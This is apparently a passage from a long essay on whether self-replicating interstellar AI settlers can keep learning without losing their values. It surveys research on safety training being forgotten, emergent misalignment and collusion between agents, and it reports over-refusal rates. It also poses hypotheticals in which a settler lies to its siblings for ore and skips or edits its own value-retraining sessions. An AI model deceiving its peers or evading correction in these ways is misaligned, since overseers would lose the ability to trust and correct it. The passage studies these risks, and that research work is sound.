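Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote in March 2026. Astra's shorthand is some evidence for the commenter's view, since the model invented a notation and used it for the rest of the game. But the games don't require building many concepts on top of one another. Members of the general public who played them for ARC Prize attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. Byrnes allows that models may match what people can learn in a minute, and a ten-minute puzzle is much closer to that than to a century of science.

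Byrnes may well be right about a lineage that has to keep founding new sciences forever, but a settler usually needs much less. The commenter argued that a model automating AI research may not need to learn anything new as deep as linear algebra, because the established fields are so well developed. The same could be true of mining, since physics and chemistry are mature and a good model knows them before launch.

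### A settler among the wrong rocks

A settler might have two ways of making parts. It collects iron grains with magnets and melts them, and it sinters rock dust, which means heating the dust until the grains fuse without melting. Hein and Baxter recommend processes like sintering because they work on many kinds of ground, whereas high-purity metals each need a specialised process. However, sintered parts are weaker. Ordinary rock dust sinters at roughly 1,100 °C, but the rubble at the new star is mostly silicon carbide and graphite, with very little iron. The drills wear out in days, and the dust comes out of the furnace still loose.

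A frozen settler can easily solve some problems by looking up the answer. For example, its instruments might identify silicon carbide, which factories on Earth use in grinding wheels. It can find in its weights or library that the powder fuses at around 2,000 °C when mixed with a little boron and carbon, and that aluminium compounds can replace the boron, which is rare in space.

With a furnace that reaches only 1,400 °C, the settler has to work out what to build. Graphite is plentiful and survives higher temperatures in a vacuum, so the settler can use it to make a hotter furnace. The new parts will be brittle, so it has to redesign its arms to keep them in compression rather than tension, and save the iron for wires and motors. This requires combining known facts in a new way. The best current models can probably do much of this, although a furnace is far less predictable than a game, and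 a settler would have to run many small trials.

Drilling takes practice. A skilled operator can tell from the vibration that a bit is about to shatter, which is hard to convey in a written note. But the settler could write control software, as Astra wrote its maze programs, and adjust it over thousands of hours. It could also train a small separate network as a tool to run the drill, without changing its own weights. So a frozen settler can acquire many skills, provided it recognises which ones it lacks.

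Ten years later the sintered parts begin to crack, in a pattern no theory from Earth predicts. The settler may find that dust from one crater makes parts that last, and use only that dust. To do this it has to find a regularity in data, which the models in CL-bench did badly at, but it doesn't need a new theory. If dust from every crater makes parts that crack, and explaining why takes several layers of concepts that nobody has thought of, the settler is in the situation Byrnes describes. A frozen machine might then have to leave for another star or stop.

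### What the makers can prepare

The makers can't simulate the actual star system, but they can simulate thousands of odd ones, with strange mixtures of rock, gravity and radiation, and score the settler on how quickly it learns each. They would also have to vary the features that accompany success, or the settler might learn the wrong goal, as the agent in CoinRun did. To check whether the settler's abilities decay, they could simulate stays of several centuries and test it at intervals. The simulations could include unforeseen combinations of known physics, but not physics the makers don't know.

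Telescopes can reduce the number of surprises in a new star system, though they reveal little about the ground ten metres down. Hein and Baxter expect the makers of a first interstellar probe to know a lot about its target before launch. Later settlers could also study neighbouring stars for centuries before sending copies to them. If they sent copies only to stars like those where the lineage had already succeeded, the lineage's Π would rise without any improvement in the machine.

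A frozen settler's makers could send it new weights that they have tested. Spacecraft operators already update software in flight, and Hein and Baxter suggest sending a newer AI to a probe if progress at home is quick. A settler travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, but a signal takes 4.4, so the makers could keep improving the AI for more than 39 years after launch and still deliver it by the time the settler arrives. Hein and Baxter also imagine a probe sending home a world model of its star system. The makers could train new weights on that model, test them and transmit them. If Byrnes is right, a frozen settler could not make sense of textbooks on a truly new science, so it would need new weights.

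Sending a settler a network of 27 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes five days at a million bits a second and nearly 14 years at a thousand. The settler must also verify that the file comes from home, since anyone who can replace its weights could also change its goals. These updates become less useful the farther the settler is from home.

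## How does continued learning change what a settler values?

A settler that trains itself instead of waiting for tested weights from home can change its values along with its skills. Researchers have measured three ways this happens in present AI models: new training erases old values, training on something narrow changes a model's character broadly, and a local reward pulls the model towards whatever behavior is rewarded. They have also seen bad conduct spread among agents that share a record, though only in small games. The idea that an agent might reason its way from many values to one simple principle rests mainly on argument.

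### Old values overwritten

A neural network uses the same weights for honesty and drilling, so training it in one can damage the other, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In a hypothetical network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, honesty requires *a* = 1 and drilling well requires *a* + *b* = 3. The makers' training in honesty left the network at *a* = 1, *b* = 0. Training it to drill moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the drilling error fastest. The two weights affect that error equally, so both rise by the same amount until *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The settler now drills perfectly, but its honesty is off by 1. The setting *a* = 1, *b* = 2 would have served both purposes. Training missed it because the drilling error is zero at both settings and doesn't measure honesty.

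In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's safety training as its first task and any later fine-tuning (further training on new material) as its second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the error on the second task, so performance on the first can get much worse even if the new data contains no harmful examples.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained small models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising texts in German and answering science questions. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests. Averaged over all six task orders, compliance rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B, and from 2.1% to 8.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The order mattered a great deal. Right after training on the science questions, Llama complied with 10.4% of the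 requests if that task came first, and with 47.7% on average if it came last.

It is unclear whether these models lost a value. Before the three tasks, Llama also refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and afterward it refused only 12.3%. So it lost a general habit of refusing, which had both protected people and annoyed them. A settler's makers would care about the result whether or not it counts as losing a value.

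A settler's values could change even if it trained only on wholesome material of its own. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined models that generate their own training material. In one system, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Tests every ten steps over 200 steps showed a gradual decline in its safety. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer did worse. It began carrying out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicking on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

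Developers on Earth can repair some of this because they choose what a model learns last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage and predicts that continual learning will remove it. A settler's makers could choose what it learns only until launch, and it would then keep learning through centuries of mining. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* makes the related point that many alignment methods assume a single base model that doesn't change.

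### Broad changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior that appears nowhere in the training data. In the experiment that made this widely known, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Similar training on matched control data didn't have this effect. The phenomenon is called emergent misalignment.

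Insecure code is only one trigger. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41%. Other researchers have used bad medical advice, or number sequences full of numbers like 666, written by a model that had been told to be malicious. According to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the same effect occurs in models that take in images.

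Most of these studies measure the effect in the same way. They ask the model a few open questions, often only eight, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Domingues and colleagues thought this too crude and built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items from the domain of the training data, so that a model trained on bad code earned nothing for writing more of it. For each kind of misconduct they computed

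Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. If a model deceives in 50% of cases before and 70% after, Δ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which means that it has moved 40% of the way from where it started to the worst possible score.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and averaged the results. Ministral-3-14B had a Δ of 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, while Qwen3.8-27B had 0.001. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. Model size didn't predict the result. The two newest models were the most resistant, which is mildly encouraging, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may be why it barely changed. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its score may reflect lost ability. The average can also hide large effects, as with Gemma-4-31B,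 which scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception.

One explanation for why a narrow lesson spreads is that the network already contains something like a malicious character, learned from human writing, and that strengthening this character is the easiest way to get good at giving bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. This makes some sense, since "be careless with people" is simpler to learn than "be careless with people, but only about money". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules but found no convincing example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

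The effect is real but fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and it stayed corrected through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and the corrected model could go bad again. This should give a settler's makers little comfort, because they could not control surface features of the training data, such as answer length, at another star.

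This mechanism is more likely to affect a settler through cheating than through its mining data, which contain no malice. Suppose a settler finds that false survey reports persuade its siblings to leave it the best ore, and then trains on its most productive decades. It would be training itself to lie, much as Composer trained itself to issue broken commands. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models that learn to cheat their reward also become misaligned in other ways. They found some effect, but at low rates on every test except Frame Colleague. So the worry has some experimental support, but the size of the danger is uncertain.

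### Rewards on the spot

A settler that keeps learning needs a training signal that measures success. The obvious ones are tonnes of ore, parts that pass inspection and finished copies. The LessWrong post describes learning on the job as a new phase of training with a new objective, to do well at whatever the job is. It compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour.

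El and Zou (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, each based on a real product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people compared two versions and chose one, and the models then trained on the winners. The models got better at winning, but in nine of ten combinations of model and type of misconduct they also misbehaved more, although their instructions told them to stay truthful. The largest jump was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts. The exception was the other model's disinformation on social media, which fell.

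The audience in this experiment rewarded persuasion, not lying, but lying sometimes helps to persuade. A settler whose training rewards finished copies would likewise learn whatever helps to finish them, including skipping the homes if that frees up iron.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove the tendency to favor what was rated highly before. Shao and colleagues gave leading models a memory of past cases and the rating each had earned. In more than 60% of test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before over what the person needed. In one case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

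Differences in growth rate can also change the values of a whole lineage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population of AI systems that humans at first penalise for misconduct. When the penalties end, the fastest-growing type takes over, so the alignment that humans installed lasts only if it helps the systems that have it to multiply. If a fully self-directed type is present and grows fastest, alignment eventually disappears.

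Settlers may keep copying themselves for a very long time, so small differences in copying speed can matter. Suppose one branch copies itself every 100 years, and another every 110 because it stops to build homes. If each branch starts with one machine and doubles every time, the faster one reaches 100 billion machines, enough to fill the galaxy, after 37 doublings. By then the slower one has doubled 33 or 34 times and is outnumbered by about ten to one, though it still has billions of machines. It would be seriously threatened only if the two branches went on to compete for the same stars. Selection also requires differences between branches. Frozen copies of one original differ only in their notes and circumstances, while learning gives each branch its own weights, which its copies inherit.

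### From many values to one

Suppose a settler leaves home with four rules: tell its siblings the truth, waste no iron, keep its pits away from the building sites, and finish the homes before making another copy of itself. After some centuries it notices that all four rules help the colony last. It concludes that this was their purpose and adopts a single principle, "make the colony last". Its behavior stays the same for a long time, because the principle and the rules recommend the same actions. Eventually, it lies to a sibling because the lie would save the colony.

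The LessWrong post takes this idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who calls it value systematisation. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring chiefly about maximising welfare. The outcome can be kind, as when people extend their concern to animals, or monstrous, as when someone decides that the way to end all suffering is to kill everyone.

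This resembles the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level because that had always led to the coin. But that agent picked up its mistake in training, without reasoning about it. A settler that systematised its values would have reasons for the new principle and would probably defend it.

According to the post, a learning agent will get into the habit of questioning goals because planning a long project means asking whether each subgoal is worth pursuing. It could then start to question its highest goals for several reasons. Two of its values may conflict, it may meet a situation on which its makers never had a clear preference, its picture of the world may change, or the developers may have asked it to reflect. The post gives this argument in response to the objection that a machine can think hard about how to reach a goal without ever asking whether the goal is worth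 reaching. It reports that several other researchers doubt that learning agents will reflect on their goals in the way it predicts.

Such reflection has lasting effects once an agent can store its conclusions. A settler might store them in notes, as in Herd's example of the widened idea of "people", or in its weights, where nobody could read them.

The post supports all this with argument and the example of human philosophers. I would not dismiss it for that reason, but it gives us no way to estimate how often systematisation would happen or how many centuries it would take.

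### Spread between copies

Settlers in one star system would probably pool what they learn so that each doesn't have to discover the brittle ground for itself. This sharing could also spread values from one settler to another.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had eight copies of a language model play a game for three rounds. Each agent started with one unit of capital and chose in every round whether to collude. Each colluder's capital was multiplied by 1.2 if enough agents colluded and by 0.8 if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and results.

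If *q* is the chance that enough others will join, colluding multiplies an agent's capital by 1.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 1 when *q* is above one half. An agent therefore has to guess what the others will do, and the shared record is its best evidence.

Han and colleagues had trained some of the models against colluding, which reduced collusion at first. When four colluders were enough to succeed, an untrained group colluded 76.8% of the time, while groups trained by two different methods did so 57.1% and 35.7% of the time. In games that needed only two or four colluders, early successes encouraged the other models, and collusion rose over the rounds. In games that needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion became rarer. So a shared record can spread good conduct as well as bad, depending on which succeeds first.

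The weights stayed fixed throughout, so a practice spread, but perhaps not a value. There is less evidence that values spread through shared training. Domingues and colleagues mention work in which one model passes traits to another through data that appear unrelated to those traits. If this happens between settlers, a settler trained on drilling records from a machine whose values had drifted could acquire those values too.

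The LessWrong post also summarises an argument by Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, about which values would spread best. A machine that wants lasting influence has a motive to shape what later machines learn, unlike one that only wants to build good homes. Influence-seeking values would therefore be over-represented among those that spread, and Mallen thinks most influence-seeking values are dangerous. As a small precedent, some chatbot personas have persuaded their users to post texts online that call up the same persona in other people's conversations. Settlers with a common memory would not need the human help that these personas relied on.

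### The case for letting values change

Changes to a settler's values could also correct errors in them. Suppose a country had launched settlers in 1800 whose values were perfectly frozen copies of its own. Many of its leading citizens thought slavery acceptable, and few gave much thought to the suffering of animals. Every colony descended from those settlers would still hold those views today and in a million years. Our own values probably contain errors that our descendants will find just as shocking, and we can't remove them before launch because we don't know what they are.

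Anthropic invites this kind of revision in its published constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company hopes its models will have. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium", a state in which it has examined its core values and endorses them as its own. If Claude disagrees after real reflection, Anthropic wants to know. Anthropic seems to believe that values an agent has thought through are sturdier than values it has merely absorbed.

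But Anthropic can hear about it and argue back or retrain the model. A settler's makers usually could not do either in time. Another benefit on the post's list is that developers could quickly retrain a learning agent when it misapplied its values in a new situation. Distance weakens this benefit too. Someone has to notice the behavior and recognize it as a mistake.

I think the argument from moral progress is a good one, but it supports less learning than it first seems to, because it only justifies changing one's values for good reasons. Llama began helping with harmful requests after training on German summaries, without having heard a persuasive case for doing so. Forgetting, emergent misalignment and the pull of a local reward all change an agent's conduct without giving it any reason to change, so there is no reason to expect them to improve it. A frozen settler can still reflect and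 write down its conclusions. Someone who wanted moral progress without the damage might prefer that, unless Byrnes's doubts about fixed weights also apply to ethics and such a machine cannot reach a truly new moral idea.

### Means and ends

Many people would say that a settler should be free to change its means, the things it wants because they lead to something else, but should keep its ends, the things it wants for their own sake. We can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why. The man in the fish example bought fish because he wanted his mother to enjoy her dinner, and he wanted that because he loved her. If he has no further answer, he has reached an end.

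Much moral progress comes from changing factual beliefs while keeping the same ends. Someone who cares about every being that can suffer, but believes that fish feel nothing, will treat fish differently after learning that they can suffer. A settler with fixed ends could improve in this way for as long as it kept learning facts. But some slaveholders knew that their slaves suffered and didn't care. No fact would have corrected them, and a settler that started with their ends would keep those ends.

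The line between means and ends is also hard to find in practice. People who have spent their lives earning money for their families sometimes keep earning it after the children have grown up and no longer need it. They have come to want the money for itself, and they may be unable to say when this happened. Training could change a settler in the same way. If it rewards mining for three hundred years because mining leads to homes, the settler may end up wanting to mine even when no homes will come of it.

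People also change their goals on purpose. Someone who takes a drug to feel less hungry weakens a basic bodily desire for the sake of their health. We don't usually call that a corruption of their values, because they did it to serve another of their values. A settler with several goals could likewise give up being honest with its siblings because it cares more about the colony.

Finally, a goal has to be expressed in words or weights, and either leaves room for interpretation. The settler that took "the people who come after" to mean its own descendants could sincerely say that its goal had never changed.

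## Can learning be limited so that the original values survive?

Training a settler to drill can damage its honesty, because the drilling error doesn't measure honesty. Its makers could use one of several methods that change the training to take honesty into account. In tests on small language models, the best of these prevented nearly all the measured damage from one round of harmless training. But every method also restricts what the network can learn, and if it protects too much of the network, the settler will learn little more than one with frozen weights.

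Neural networks face a tradeoff between keeping what they have learned and learning something new, which researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn, when nothing is done to protect what it already knows. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally hard tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and some did worse. These scores were for new tasks, so the decline was a failure to learn rather than forgetting of old tasks.

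A simulated ant-like robot had the same problem on a floor that never changed. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt. Most of the network's units had become nearly inactive, and its weights had grown steadily.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training that also resets a tiny number of the least-used units to random values. In a layer of 512 units, it reset about one every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning, apparently indefinitely. A penalty on large weights also worked well in many cases. *FIRE* (2026) summarises other remedies, which partly reset the weights or hold them near their starting values.

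Resetting units could damage a settler's values. Continual backpropagation scores a unit by how much it has contributed, mostly over the last few hundred updates. The units that make a settler stop work on command might contribute nothing for decades, so they would be among the first to be reset. The picture experiments could not reveal this problem, because they either kept training the network on the old categories or never tested it on them again.

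Language models lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time, and regularly measured how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown came later in larger models, and they fitted its onset with

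T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A network ten times larger therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long.

For a network of 27 billion weights, the unrounded formula gives about 27 trillion tokens, a rough guess because the network is 86 times larger than any tested. A settler that trained on 5 million tokens a day would take about 15,000 years to reach that total. However, its training before launch counts toward the total, and so does its ancestors' training, because each copy inherits its parent's weights and their wear.

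Loss of plasticity is also milder when the world changes slowly, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). Landing at a new star would be an abrupt change, but the centuries of mining afterward would mostly bring gradual change. Loss of plasticity is therefore less urgent for a settler's makers than value drift. It develops slowly and makes a settler less capable without giving it a new goal.

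### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation tries to keep old behaviour by holding some weights nearly still. Before the new training starts, engineers run the network on examples of the behaviour they want to keep and estimate each weight's importance, meaning how sensitive the network's error is to changes in that weight. During the new training, they add a penalty for moving a weight away from its starting value. The penalty grows with the weight's importance and with the square of the distance moved. The effect is like attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

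Suppose the new task alone would shift each of two weights by 1. If *s* is the actual shift, the task loss for each weight is ½(*s* − 1)², half the squared distance from the shift the task wants. The penalty is ½λF*s*², where λ sets the overall strength. The total is smallest when

*s* = 1 / (1 + λF)

When λ is 1, a weight with importance 100 moves 1/101 (about 0.0099) of the way to the value that is best for the task, while a weight with importance 0.01 moves 1/1.01 (about 0.99) of the way.

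If the makers are more cautious and set λ to 100, the important weight moves only 0.0001, but the unimportant one now moves 0.5, so the network loses half of a change that would have done little harm.

The method also assumes that the weights measured as important at launch remain the important ones. But a weight that did not matter then may matter after many others have changed. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) doubt this assumption for very large networks, where many different settings of the weights work equally well.

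### Rehearsal and projection

Replay lets every weight change, but engineers store examples of the network's old behaviour before the new training starts and mix them into the training data to help preserve that behaviour. In the version called dark experience replay, they also store the scores that the original network gave to each possible next token. The training then minimises the error on the new task plus the squared difference between the network's current scores and the stored ones.

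The two-weight network from the example of honesty and drilling shows why including honesty examples helps. The network starts at *a* = 1, *b* = 0. Honesty requires *a* = 1, and drilling requires *a* + *b* = 3. With honesty examples in the mixture, the error is zero only at *a* = 1, *b* = 2, so training ends there.

Gradient projection also stores examples, but uses them only to check each update. The engineers compute the update for the new task and the direction that would improve performance on the stored examples. If the two conflict, the engineers remove the part of the update that opposes that direction. Otherwise, they leave the update unchanged.

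In the two-weight network, suppose the first drilling update raises both weights by 0.1, to *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.1. The next drilling update would again raise both equally, but correcting honesty now requires lowering *a*. Projection removes all of the rise in *a* and keeps the rise in *b*. Training then continues until *b* = 1.9, where *a* + *b* = 3. The settler drills perfectly, and its honesty is off by 0.1 instead of 1.

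The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the stored examples. Projection also helps little when the new task directly opposes the old behaviour, because removing the conflicting part of the update removes most of what the model would have learned.

### One round of maths training

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods on LLaMA2-7B. They first trained it for safety on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on a new skill and counted how many harmful requests it complied with, averaged over three test sets. When the new skill was maths, they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless problems, and the methods that store examples kept 250 from the safety training.

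| Method | Harmful requests complied with, after maths | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests complied with, after coding | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Replay and projection nearly eliminated the damage but lowered maths scores by two or three points. Weight consolidation worked badly. After maths training, the model still complied with almost half the harmful requests. After coding training, the method protected safety better but destroyed more than half of the skill the model was supposed to learn. A third kind of training, on judging whether film reviews were positive, did little damage even without protection, and the model complied with 6.2%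 of harmful requests.

Alssum and colleagues then made the task harder by replacing a tenth of the maths data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Compliance with harmful requests was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with projection and 2.3% with replay. Projection would be expected to protect less well when the new data contradict what the model learned earlier. With 30% harmful data, replay kept compliance to 4.8%. With 10% harmful data, cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised replay's compliance rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

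They also tried a method that needs no stored examples. It penalises any difference between the internal signals of the original model and those of the learning model as both process the new data. When a tenth of the data was harmful, compliance was 2.7%, about as low as with replay. When a fifth was harmful, compliance jumped to 55.6%. This jump should worry a settler's makers, because they can't know how much of its future experience will teach the wrong lesson. If false survey reports won it the best ore for decades, its records of those years would act as harmful data, although nobody had planted them.

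Replay made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In the runs where a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained on maths refused 14.4% of these requests with replay, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. For the model trained on coding, the figures were 16.1% and 0.9%. The rates without replay were low partly because those models readily complied with requests of any kind.

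The results were similar on two other models. After maths training, Mistral-7B complied with 83.7% of harmful requests without protection and 7.1% with replay, while its maths score was only slightly lower with replay (48.2%, compared with 49.8% without). Gemma-2B complied with 78.8% without protection and 4.0% with replay, and its maths score was slightly higher with replay.

### What a rehearsal preserves

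The stored lessons used in replay can contain either the answers the makers consider right or the answers the original model would have given. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado distinguished between the two. During each of three successive tasks, they repeated a set of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests even before it was trained on the new tasks. Over the three task orders in this comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 69.6%. Training it to match the original model's scores left compliance at 46.7%, close to where it began. Training it on the supplied answers cut compliance to 1.0%, but the model then refused 66.4% of the hardest harmless requests, up from 13.0% originally. Combining the two methods gave 7.1% compliance and 60.5% refusal on the same measures. Scores on the three new tasks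 were much the same with every method, so a test of skills would not have revealed the over-refusal.

If a settler's makers wanted houses but it left home caring about ore, matching the original model's answers would preserve that flaw. Rehearsing the makers' own answers might correct it, but might also push the settler far past what they intended. For example, a settler that had practised "do not dig near the building sites" for three hundred years might stop digging anywhere.

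Measuring a network's internal signals is not a safe substitute for testing its behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's internal signals that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which other researchers have linked to refusal. On a scale where 1 means no change, its similarity to the original direction was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.72 after training on the supplied answers. Although the direction changed by almost the same amount in both models, one complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%.

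### Many tasks in a row

A settler would go through far more than one round of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, coding, finance and science in turn. Its safety score, an average of refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias out of 100, fell from 91.4 to 24.9. When they mixed 10% safety data into every stage, a simple form of replay, the score ended at 50.9. That is much worse than replay did in the other experiments, though the measures differ and the safety data came from elsewhere.

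Guo and colleagues' own method combines projection with a repair step. It identifies the few combinations of weights that matter most for safe answers and removes most of each update's effect on them. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below its original level, the model gets a little more safety training. Over five repeated runs of the first three subjects, only three of the fifteen training rounds required a repair.

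With this method the score was 81.6 after five subjects, far better than the unprotected model's 24.9, but it still fell by about two points per subject. At that rate, it would reach 24.9 after about 34 subjects. Nobody has run the experiment that long, and the decline might level off or speed up.

The repair step may explain some of the loss, because it checks only refusals. If it kept the refusal rate within 5% of the original, refusals can account for at most 1.7 of the 6.2 points lost over the first three subjects. The rest would have to come from truthfulness and bias, which did not trigger repairs.

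Projection could also leave too little capacity for new learning. New learning can't freely use the combinations of weights that projection protects, and Guo and colleagues warn that a long enough series of subjects might exhaust the rest. They saw no sign of this after five subjects.

### Choosing what to learn from

Makers could also keep the training method and filter the experiences the AI learns from. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that some harmless examples damage safety much more than others. The most damaging are those that would change the weights most, often because the target answer is very short where the model would have written a long one. Training on them pushed models back towards how they behaved before their safety training.

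One filter keeps only the 20% of training examples in each batch whose pull on the model is closest to the middle of the range. Over four successive tasks, it cut average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Weight consolidation cut compliance to 17.4% in Qwen but only to 40.2% in LLaMA. The filter needs no stored safety examples, but it increases computation by 51%.

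Filtering out the examples that change the weights most would suit a settler less well than a chatbot. An example changes the weights a lot when the model's prediction is far from the right answer, so the filter will tend to drop surprising examples. If a settler's sintered parts crack in a pattern no theory predicts, it needs to learn from those parts. Bach and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off. Training only on the examples that changed the weights least preserved safety best, but it lowered the models' task scores by one or two points.

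### Repeating the value training

A settler could also carry its original value training with it and repeat it at intervals, for example once a decade.

Suppose each decade of mining adds 10 points of damage to some behaviour, and repeating the value training at the end of the decade removes 90% of the accumulated damage. After the first repeat, 1 point remains. The next decade brings the damage to 11 points, and the second repeat cuts it to 1.1. The remainder levels off at about 1.11. Now suppose that mining also does 1 point of damage per decade to a behaviour that the stored examples don't cover. Nothing repairs that damage, so it reaches 30 points after three hundred years. Guo and colleagues' model lost roughly the same amount with every subject, which looks more like the second pattern than the first.

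The settler also has to run the repeat sessions itself. One that had come to care about ore would have a reason to skip a session or edit the examples beforehand. Frequent sessions would help, because a settler that had changed only slightly since the last one would probably still be willing to run the next. But they would also leave less of its training for what it needs to learn.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to teach a model new preferences while keeping the old ones. It trained the model on six sets of preferences in turn, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The method replays old examples, reduces the training on those the model already handles well, and halves the part of each new update that overlaps with earlier ones. The final average score across all six sets was 37.7, compared with 22.3 for ordinary training in sequence,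 26.1 for weight consolidation and 38.0 for a model that learned all six at once.

A model can learn several sets of values one after another and forget almost nothing, at least when the sets are broadly compatible. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting a value from a conflict between two values that can't both be satisfied, and most current methods, they note, deal only with forgetting. If a settler has to choose between finishing the homes and making another copy of itself before its iron runs out, it can remember both instructions perfectly and still not know which comes first. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety rules in frozen layers and letting small added modules learn everything else, which would work only if a network's values can be confined to particular layers.

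### From refusals to a settler's values

The results from these methods are strong evidence that ordinary forgetting can be prevented over a short period, and a settler's makers would be foolish to let it train without something like replay. But Alssum and colleagues tested only one later task, Guo and colleagues tested at most five, and all of these experiments used models with about 9 billion weights or fewer. Forgetting too slow to notice over five tasks could still matter over thousands.

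Most of the tests also used refusal of harmful requests as a proxy for values. A refusal usually shows in the first few words of an answer, and other research that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite suggests that safety training is concentrated there. This makes refusal easy to damage, but also easy to rehearse with a few hundred examples. Wanting to finish the homes would instead show up in thousands of decisions about iron, furnaces and time, most of which would look reasonable on their own, and it is much harder to write down as a set of questions with right answers.

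Even a good replay set would contain only situations its makers had thought of. It probably wouldn't include one where nobody comes for three hundred years and the settler mistakes its own descendants for the people who come after. Replay could preserve every stored answer while the settler's behavior in that situation changed completely.

The settler could write new examples as new situations arose, but if its values had already shifted, the examples would reflect the shifted values. It could instead give the new cases to an unchanged copy of the original and store its answers. Those answers would show what the original would do in situations its makers never imagined, but not whether its makers would have approved.

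## How would a settler with a fixed goal and a learning world model work?

The methods that limit learning are all meant to protect values stored in the same weights as the settler's skills. Its makers could instead keep the goal in a separate part that never changes and let only the world model learn. The settler could then revise any of its beliefs without changing its goal.

### Prediction, scoring and planning

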